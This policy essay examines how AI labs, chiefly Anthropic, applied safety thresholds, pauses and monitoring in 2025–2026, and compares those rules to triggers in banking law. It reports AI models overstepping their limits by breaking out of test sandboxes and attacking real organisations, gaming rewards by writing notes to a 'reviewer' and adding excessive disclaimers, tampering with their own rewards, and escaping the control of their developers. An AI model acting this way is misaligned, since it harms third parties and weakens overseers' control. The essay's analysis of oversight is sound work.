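Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic tested whether it could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Staff had concluded that every earlier model was below the threshold for this capability, but they could not determine whether Opus 4 had crossed it.

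The policy then in force required Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed the threshold unless it could show that the model had not. Anthropic could not show this for Opus 4, so it released the model with stronger security for its weights and with filters aimed at questions about weapons. It had defined these safeguards in advance and could switch them on the day the model went on sale, whereas OpenAI had no standard ready when Astra approached Critical.

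Anthropic also decided that Opus 4 had not crossed a higher threshold for autonomy, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), so the rule did not lead to restrictions in every case.

Nobody knows whether the safeguards prevented an attack. AI Governance Tracker's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates the evidence on these weapons as uncertain, partly because attackers may still struggle to get materials. But the decision placed little burden on Anthropic, and waiting for certainty would have meant waiting for evidence of serious harm.

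Until then the policy had mattered mainly for misuse by people, as *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) acknowledged that October. They wrote the report, which covers the danger of a model undermining its developers, as practice for duties the policy might later impose. Other colleagues and METR then reviewed it. Few other parts of any framework have been rehearsed this way, with staff carrying out the real task before anything depended on it.

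### Mythos Preview and the spring of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability, to selected partners. Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, so its executives made this decision at their own discretion.

This is the best example in Anthropic's record of the value of discretion, because executives who looked only for a crossed threshold would have found no reason to hold the model back. But because Anthropic acted without a rule, outsiders could not tell how capable a model had to be before the company would restrict it, or what would persuade it to widen access. Anthropic later divided access in a similar way, releasing Claude Fable 5 generally with filters that block prohibited hacking work and giving some partners Mythos 5 without those filters.

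Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes other slowdowns that year. In February, staff noticed that Mythos Preview had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" during reinforcement learning, even on tasks that did not mention one. It was also earning rewards for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic responded quickly, without requiring proof that the model was dangerous. It discarded only three days of training, changed the tasks and restarted from an earlier copy of the model.

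By spring, Anthropic's teams were producing reinforcement learning environments, the tasks and scoring rules a model trains on, faster than anyone could check them. In April the company imposed a freeze of about a month on all changes to the environments in use. It found problems in more than 10% of them, from broken tasks to rewards that a model could win by cheating. Teams had to fix these environments and have them certified again before they could be used in training again.

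That was a good condition for restarting, but people still had to apply it carefully. Anthropic admits that reviewers sometimes dismissed its monitors' warnings as false alarms and left flawed environments in training for too long. On-call staff at OpenAI made much the same mistake in June when they let the hacking test continue.

Also in April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left pretraining and reinforcement learning to work on safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. The reassignment came more than three months before Anthropic disclosed the incidents that led to that summer's pauses, but *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin,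 2026) reported it alongside the pauses, which makes it look like a response to the same incidents.

Anthropic did not publish the exit criteria, so outsiders cannot judge how strict they were. But because Anthropic set them at the start, managers could tell a product team that wanted its engineers back which conditions had to be met first.

### The pauses after the July incidents

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were taking hacking tests built by an outside partner. The partner had told Claude in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

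Five days later, the UK AI Security Institute reported problems in its own tests of Mythos 5, in which it had deliberately allowed internet access. The model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Anthropic paused external hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its internal ones. It also paused the riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. During that time it built a monitor that blocks an agent's attempt to escape a test before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person, and it adapted a second version for training. By August 31 both kinds of test and most of the training had resumed, but some high-risk environments remained paused pending a manual review or a better monitor.

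The policy did not require these pauses, and Anthropic did not mention the policy when it explained them. The company told Mills and Sabin that it wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes. This gave some of the work a natural condition for restarting, since staff could check whether a monitor was running. Like OpenAI, Anthropic did not publish how many jobs it had stopped.

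The policy fit these incidents poorly because its thresholds measure what a model can do. Anthropic attributed the incidents partly to weak containment and partly to the models' tendencies. The models explained away signs that the internet was real and were willing to cause harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic had described both tendencies in earlier system cards, so staff knew about them, but no capability threshold required staff to change how they ran hacking tests.

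An experiment supports the decision to pause training as well as testing. Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments in which cheating had been rewarded or could be. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own rewards. The same model before this training, and several that Anthropic had released, did not misbehave as much. The company doesn't claim that flawed environments were the only cause, and a model may behave differently on a live network than in a simulation.

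Anthropic also wrote new instructions for organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. Before each evaluation, testers should check that the sandbox has no internet connection and that the task is solvable, because agents often look for other routes when it isn't. If a run leaves its permitted scope, a monitor should end it and alert a person. This instruction to stop is more definite than most of those in the company's main policy.

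Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, called for "predictable, verifiable pacing" in place of ad hoc slowdowns (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). His criticism fits the record, because a rival with the same kind of policy could have had the same incidents and continued training without breaking any promise.

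### Would anyone notice the next one?

Anthropic searched for incidents of its own only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), an AI agent first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. The search missed a set of transcripts that staff came across in August while gathering records for METR. That set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

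The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

The January incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months. When Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage from Opus 4.6 in February, it did not know that an early version of the model had entered someone else's system. A trigger can't help during a capability jump if no one has read the logs that contain the evidence for it.

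Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

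That is a worrying reason for reassurance, because a sudden capability jump would remove the limits the reviewers were relying on. Anthropic acknowledged this problem in its August Risk Report, which lists as a limitation the possibility that a model's abilities and inclinations "might change suddenly with scale".

Jurkovic and colleagues, who reviewed the report, thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested, based on some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version. However, their review was fairly light, because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not inspect the monitoring themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions after receiving its comments.

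So far, misbehaving agents have left plenty of evidence in their written reasoning and in logs. Rein (2026) warns in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that this may not last, and recommends protecting the systems that record what agents do as carefully as any other critical security system. Anthropic could find its January incident in August because the transcripts still existed and were unaltered.

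### The research threshold, met by forecast

Anthropic has promised to delay its own models only in connection with automated research, so that threshold could have the largest consequences of any in its policy. The most relevant way to cross it in 2026 was for the pace of progress to double, compared with both the company's earlier record and what it would expect without much help from AI. AI must also be a plausible cause of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, because models do not necessarily improve twice as fast as a result.

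The assessment changed several times in 2026:

| Date | Who | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold |
| May | METR | The risk was very low, but Anthropic's evidence did not establish this |
| August | Anthropic | AI was speeding up research by less than a factor of two |
| November 5 | METR | The July models had plausibly crossed the threshold |
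| November 9 | Anthropic | Its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, had not met it, though this was uncertain |
| November 10 | Anthropic | The company had met it, judging by expected future models and its overall pace |

The early evidence was poor. For its February report, Anthropic surveyed staff about how they used the model. METR (2026) objected that the sample was too small, the questions too coarse and the framing faulty, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic's argument also left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before it could do all of it. METR accepted the conclusion only because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model, and would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone.

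By August, Anthropic's most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning that models scored so well that the tests no longer showed further gains, and this lowered the company's confidence in its assessment (Benzinga, 2026). METR's staff had the same difficulty with their tests of public models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded that the abilities most relevant to AI research were rising fast and becoming harder to measure. As its models approach a threshold, a company could therefore lose the ability to tell whether they have reached it.

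METR's assessment at Anthropic avoided part of this problem by measuring the pace across many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The figure was only 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR said this might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

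Outsiders could not have made this measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone are consistent with progress having jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. Data on unreleased models ruled out that explanation and raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

A rough calculation shows why informed people could disagree about whether this met the definition. If the earlier pace is 1, the new pace is 1.9, a gain of 0.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, the pace without AI would have been about 1.18, and the actual pace was 1.6 times that, which is short of double. At the top of the confidence interval, 2.8, the same calculation gives just over 2. So the threshold lay within the uncertainty of the best available measurement. Zinner reports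 that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed it by July 15.

The last part of the definition was easier to satisfy. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Anthropic eventually relied on the provision that lets it count an expected doubling. In its first investor filing, on October 26, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. According to Zinner, it added a week later that this had already happened.

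A forecast is quicker to make than a measurement but harder for outsiders to check. The November 10 filing did not identify the future models or state how much acceleration the company expected from them. METR saw some of Anthropic's forecasts but could not publish them. Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That aim is reasonable, since publishing a method for faster research would spread the danger, but the redactions also leave the public dependent on the company and a few evaluators to assess its forecasts.

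The policy clearly shaped the finding, because Anthropic could not have made the declaration without the policy's definition. But the policy may not have determined the timing. Anthropic was about to sell shares, which gave it legal reasons to tell investors about foreseeable risks. Zinner found the declaration only in the filing, with no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

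Meeting the threshold triggered the policy's plans for security, testing and monitoring, but did not require the company to restrict a model. One of those plans is to have AI search the logs of critical development work. It addresses the risk, described in the filing, that the company "may lose visibility" into work that Claude increasingly does.

It is also unclear whether either of the promised delays could have applied. Both concern a model that has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic had judged the day before that its newest released model had not. A company can consistently hold that its overall progress qualifies even though no current model does, but the policy does not seem to specify what the company should stop doing after such a finding.

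### A six-week delay and a 14-day wait

Twenty days later, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said it had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security" before training the next generation. Neither an incident nor a credible concern that one had occurred prompted the decision.

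Amodei described a later start to the first stage of training, though some headlines called it a pause on releases. Anthropic could meanwhile keep improving models it had already pretrained. In the comments on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asked whether the company might have just finished a round of pretraining and be using its computers for the next stage anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Evaluators inside the company could settle the question by checking its schedules and computing records from before the decision.

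The same essay describes changes that would be harder to fake. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

The delay was probably a discretionary decision by executives who shared the concerns behind the policy. Amodei's announcement did not mention the research threshold, and the reason he gave would have applied without it. The timing suggests that the threshold may still have influenced the delay, since Anthropic already expected future models to speed up its research dramatically when it postponed the next one.

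Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, six weeks also holds back about as much progress as twelve weeks would have before. The company's shares rose 15.9% that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), but this is weak evidence that investors did not mind the delay, since rumours that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption were also circulating.

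Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. This is better than a fixed end date, because time alone does not make the next model safer. But Amodei did not announce what would satisfy the company, so the executives who want to train the model will decide whether their standard has been met. The company's planned policy on the pace of development, due by January 15, would be a good place to write that standard down.

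Amodei also proposed a law requiring companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Until now its policy has covered internal use mainly through reports, so a fixed waiting period for its staff is rare. A waiting period also works when nobody yet understands the model, because staff do not have to prove that it is dangerous before holding it back.

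Fourteen days would be enough to run standard tests, brief the people in charge and set up monitoring, but probably not to investigate a surprising result or get a serious outside opinion. OpenAI took 26 days to confirm its suspicion about Astra, and METR spent eleven weeks measuring the pace of Anthropic's research. Someone also has to judge whether a model is "significantly" more powerful, and a company in a hurry could decide that it is not. A trial that ended automatically after 14 days, whatever the tests had found, would be much weaker than one that required a named person to approve the model's use.

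### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind has acted under its framework at least once. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, though not the dangerous level itself. It responded by planning more frequent tests and speeding up its work on safeguards. Like Anthropic with Opus 4, Google DeepMind had decided in advance to act before it was certain, and the response did not require it to withhold the model.

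The Wall Street Journal has since reported that Gemini hacked three companies, the first known breakout by one of Google's models. Rein groups this case with those at OpenAI and Anthropic. When Anthropic disclosed its training pauses at the end of August, Nolan described it as only the second leading lab to reveal such a step, after OpenAI. Employees of Google DeepMind and Meta did sign that summer's open letter to ask the US government to help build a way to slow AI development.

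Outside evaluators have seen part of how these companies manage the risks. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the danger of AI agents escaping control inside the companies that develop them. xAI did not take part. Such an exercise can reveal weak monitoring, but it cannot replace a published account of what executives knew when a threshold came into question, what they decided and which rule they followed.

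## Whether companies keep rules that have become costly

Anthropic delayed its next model in November 2026, nine months after deleting its promise to pause if it could not make a model safe enough. Its leaders were evidently willing to bear a large cost without a rule requiring it, but nobody could have forced them to delay if they had decided otherwise. An AI company can usually rewrite a framework it finds too expensive, whereas a soldier who breaks the rules of engagement may face a court martial, and Ontario's hospitals had to report their checklist use to a ministry.

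Economists would expect some rewriting, because the plan that looked best beforehand may no longer look best when the bill arrives. The main revisions so far have gone in both directions:

| Date | Framework | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic, second version | Widened the exception that let it lower safeguards because of a rival |
| April 2025 | OpenAI, second version | Replaced a fixed limit on the risk left after safeguards with a duty to "sufficiently minimize" it, and added an exception for rivals' releases |
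| September 2025 | Google DeepMind, third version | Added a threshold for harmful manipulation and extended safety cases to some internal use |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.0 | Dropped the promise to pause and added Risk Reports |
| August 2026 | OpenAI, rewrite announced | Kept the thresholds of April 2025 in use for the time being |

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic used to describe its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. According to GovAI's analysis, the exceptions grew over time. In 2023 the company could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version let it lower its safeguards if any rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds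 without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to work hard to persuade the US government to act. This clause was in a footnote, and many readers took the promise to be unconditional.

Before version 3.0, Anthropic's policy set strict future requirements that the company could lower if rivals lagged behind. Version 3.0 sets weaker ones, which Anthropic will raise if others do the same or if it has a clear lead. Security good enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model's weights became a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in use, and it promised a significant effort to match a rival's better protections where the cost is comparable. The promises it gave up would have cost much more to keep than the safeguards it retained.

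Anthropic explained in February that the thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the biology tests that staff could run quickly, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Such ambiguous results made a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act, and governments had moved slowly anyway. A single company might also be unable to build some of the stricter protections. Anthropic cited a RAND report that calls the highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible". Its underlying worry was that less careful rivals would take the lead if it stopped alone.

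Some of this was new information, which is a good reason to change a plan. Nobody knew in 2023 how hard it would be to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. But Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise that year. A promise to pause matters most when competitors carry on, since a company loses much less ground to competitors if they all pause too.

Critics therefore saw the change as a broken promise. GovAI reports their complaint that Anthropic had made the commitment look more binding than it was, and agrees that the company failed to correct that impression. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, writing for GovAI, disliked version 3.0 at first but came to see it more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. If it had kept the promise and relied on the exception, it would have had an incentive to argue that its models added little risk, even if they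 added a lot. They preferred an honest statement of what the company would do. They also thought it could easily have promised more, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval before deploying models above some level of ability.

The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a threshold had been crossed, because doing so could have forced an expensive pause. This matters for any rule that triggers an expensive action, because a stricter consequence can make a company less honest about whether the threshold has been crossed, unless someone outside the company decides.

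The timing of the change supports the critics. Anthropic removed its research threshold from the policy in the same month that it found it difficult to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed it. That threshold covered a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and crossing it required a written case that the company had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 kept only a higher threshold, two years of AI progress in one, which Anthropic declared in November that it had met. The lower threshold's requirement would probably have taken effect in 2026. Anthropic replies that it restructured the policy in public and before reaching the higher levels, which is better than quietly ignoring it. Both points are fair, but Anthropic removed the requirement before anyone could see whether it would comply.

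### OpenAI's exception and its rewrite

OpenAI never deleted a promise as prominent as Anthropic's, but its policy has an exception for rivals' releases that lets it relax its safeguards without rewriting the policy. The relaxed safeguards must still be more protective than the rival's, but if the rival's model had almost no protection, OpenAI could meet that condition by doing very little. Limiting the exception therefore depends mostly on the separate condition that the change must not meaningfully add to the overall risk.

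According to Constantin, OpenAI announced on August 18, 2026, that it was rewriting the framework because the text, most of it from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. It is not clear from the announcement whether the new rules will be stricter. The new standard for resuming work on a Critical model and the new exception for rivals' releases will be especially useful for judging this.

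Rewriting rules after an accident can be sensible. The US Navy did so after the attack on the *Stark*, but the captains who had to follow the new rules did not write them.

### Triggers set in law: failing banks

American bank regulators once had much the same freedom as AI companies. During the 1980s they let many insolvent savings institutions stay open, hoping they would recover, and the eventual losses grew. Congress responded in 1991 with a system called prompt corrective action, under which a bank's capital determines what regulators must do. Capital is what the owners would have left if the bank sold all its assets and repaid all its debts.

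The law sorts banks into five categories, from well capitalised to critically undercapitalised. An undercapitalised bank must submit a plan to rebuild its capital, normally within 45 days, and limit its growth. If its tangible equity, a strict measure of capital, falls to 2% of its assets, regulators must generally close or take control of it within 90 days. This is much firmer than any AI framework, because a set number triggers action by a deadline and the bank can't amend the rule.

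The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed prompt corrective action in 2011. More than 300 banks had failed since 2007, at an estimated cost of almost $60 billion to the fund that insures deposits. The auditors concluded that the system had not achieved its main purpose of preventing widespread losses to the fund. Losses as a share of assets were similar whether or not a failed bank had gone through the process first. The comparison can't show what would have happened without the law, and the crisis was unusually severe. But the auditors gave a convincing explanation that capital is a lagging measure, because a bank has usually been in trouble for a while by the time its capital falls.

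A simplified example shows why. A bank has $1,000 million in loans and owes its depositors $920 million, so its capital is $80 million, or 8% of its assets. Land prices collapse, and the bank is now certain to lose $100 million on loans to builders. It is already insolvent, but its accounts still show 8% because it records losses only as borrowers stop paying. Suppose it records $20 million in losses a quarter and the trigger is 4%.

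| Quarters after the collapse | Reported capital | Share of assets | Trigger fired? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $80 million | 8.0% | No |
| 1 | $60 million | 6.1% | No |
| 2 | $40 million | 4.2% | No |
| 3 | $20 million | 2.1% | Yes |
| 4 | $0 | 0% | Yes |

The trigger fires nine months late, one quarter before the capital is gone. Bankers can lengthen the delay by putting off admitting that a loan has gone bad, and they have good reason to. The auditors found earlier warning in other signs, such as weak earnings, poor-quality loans and heavy lending to a single sector, and recommended that regulators consider adding triggers.

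AI companies have the same problem, but their tests are slower and their models change faster. A model overshoots a threshold by roughly the rate of progress multiplied by the delay, so the same delay matters more as progress speeds up. METR's November finding about Anthropic's research threshold concerned models that were sixteen weeks old. Anthropic's best models had gained 13 points on the Epoch index in about five months. At that rate they would gain nearly 10 points in sixteen weeks, compared with fewer than 4 at the earlier pace of about a point a month. Anthropic also supported a laboratory trial of biological risk, and found that such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

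Putting a trigger into law can stop a company from waiving it, but the trigger will still fire late if it relies on a measurement that comes late. The best triggers for a sudden jump would rely on something a company can measure before anyone uses the model.

### What outsiders can now enforce

Under California's Senate Bill 53, a large developer that breaks its published framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. But the developer can change the framework with immediate effect, and has 30 days afterward to publish a significant change and its reasons. Requiring even 30 days' notice before a change would stop a company from rewriting a rule on the day it became inconvenient, though the two-year delay Kydland and Prescott suggested would be far too slow for AI.

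Anthropic meets its legal duties partly through a Frontier Compliance Framework that is separate from its voluntary policy, and OpenAI has its Frontier Governance Framework. A company could keep its most ambitious promises in the voluntary document and put only what it is sure to do in the legal one.

Companies that sign the EU code of practice agree to proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable, using criteria they have written down. The weakness is that each company writes its own criteria. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the AI Act behind the code applies to Meta too. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for providers of general-purpose models. For a company with sales of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion, enough to affect a launch decision.

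The first large legal test of a lab's safety promises relies on older law. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges violations of California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits fraudulent business practices, and asks the court to end a public nuisance. It also seeks $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, any profits from the practices, and orders to change them. The complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

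Bonta calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive, an allegation no court has ruled on yet. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), a company spokesperson says the suit singles out one company for a problem every major lab has identified. If the state wins, companies will find it harder to quietly abandon public safety promises. Lawyers may also advise them to promise less, since a vague statement is harder to prove false.

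Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized part of it as "police yourselves". On December 3 the White House set deadlines, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The companies must set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

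| Source of the duty | What a company must do | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California's Senate Bill 53 | Follow its published framework, and explain changes within 30 days | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU code of practice and AI Act | Proceed only if the risk meets the company's own criteria | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | Avoid misleading the public | $2,500 per violation, and possibly lost profits |
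| White House Accord | Set up a safety team and hire an outside auditor | None |

An auditor can check whether a company kept a rule only if the rule is specific enough to make a violation clear. An auditor reading Anthropic's policy in November could have confirmed that the company had declared its research threshold met, but would have found little that the policy then required the company to stop. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering making the accord binding. For now, a company that misses the December date risks embarrassment and the administration's displeasure.

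### A shared limit on pretraining loss

Companies mostly justify their exceptions by pointing to rivals, so a limit that all of them accept would remove that excuse. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed such a limit, based on pretraining loss.

Loss measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The text is divided into tokens, which are words or parts of words. If the model gives the correct token at position i a probability pᵢ, the loss over N tokens is

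L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ,

and perplexity, the other common measure, is e raised to the power L. A lower loss is better. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss on its own unpublished code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that its models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. In the first case the model typically gave the right token a probability of 37%, and in the second 47%.

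Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but writes that he doesn't know what they will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them. He wants developers to commit to stopping at a common limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to reading a model's chain of thought.

Unlike a list of dangerous abilities, a trigger based on loss would fire even if nobody had imagined the danger. It would also fire early, because a company knows the loss before reinforcement learning begins and before staff start relying on the model. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and his reply of December 4 included Anthropic's own loss curve. But he thought loss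 would make a poor limit by itself.

His main objection is that loss misses everything a model learns afterwards. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives his figures for four OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137, against 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. OpenAI's own curve supports his objection, because it shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. A loss limit would have missed nearly all the progress reasoning models made in that time.

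Kaplan also worries that companies whose pretraining is restricted would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. Anthropic has some evidence of that danger, since flawed training environments contributed to its recent incidents.

Comparing companies would also be difficult. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) notes that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two companies' models predict a document equally well, with a total loss of 1,000. If one company divides the document into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their losses per token are 1.00 and 0.77, and the second company seems far closer to the limit. Measuring loss per character on a shared text would fix this. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*,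 Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a third party could easily prepare such a text.

Cheating is a harder problem. A model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero has an infinite loss on any text containing a Z, yet it could be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but Larsen and colleagues expect subtler ones, as well as disputes over what counts as cheating. Kaplan thinks a company could worsen its model's score while barely reducing its ability.

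The objection most relevant to sudden jumps is that research would continue under the limit, so companies would accumulate better training methods that they weren't using. If they later lifted the limit, or one of them broke it, applying all these methods at once could quickly make up much of the lost ground and cause the kind of sudden capability jump the limit was meant to prevent. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal because the time gained would be useful and companies might lift the limit gradually, but they would prefer to restrict new training methods as well.

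Kaplan would add measures of a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. The last two would bring back some of the difficulties Anthropic has had with its own thresholds, but a company would find it harder to hold down all the scores than just one.

Neither company has agreed to a number. According to The Rupture Brief, OpenAI's proposal doesn't name anyone to check the scores. Kaplan suggests evaluators working inside the labs. Larsen and colleagues made their support conditional on a reasonable third party judging compliance. Without a third party, each company would measure its own compliance, as hospitals in Ontario did.

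### Anthropic's planned policy on pace

Anthropic's promise of a policy on the pace of development appears in its roadmap, a list of public goals that the company says are not hard commitments. It has met at least one of these goals early. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in February the company aimed to build, by January 1, 2027, an internal method for defeating its own weapons filters that worked at least as well as the attempts of all the outsiders it pays to try. It had only moderate confidence that it would succeed, and it finished on October 6. Anthropic judged the result itself, and the goal did not require it to delay a model, so this is better evidence of competence than of willingness to make a large sacrifice.

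The pace policy could be much more expensive to follow. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic will explain why if it decides not to publish the policy in January. Dario Amodei wants Congress to pass speed limits for every leading company, which would bind Anthropic's rivals too. He also says that stopping AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable. If Anthropic publishes the policy before Congress passes such a law, it will have to state what it will do when a competitor does not slow down.
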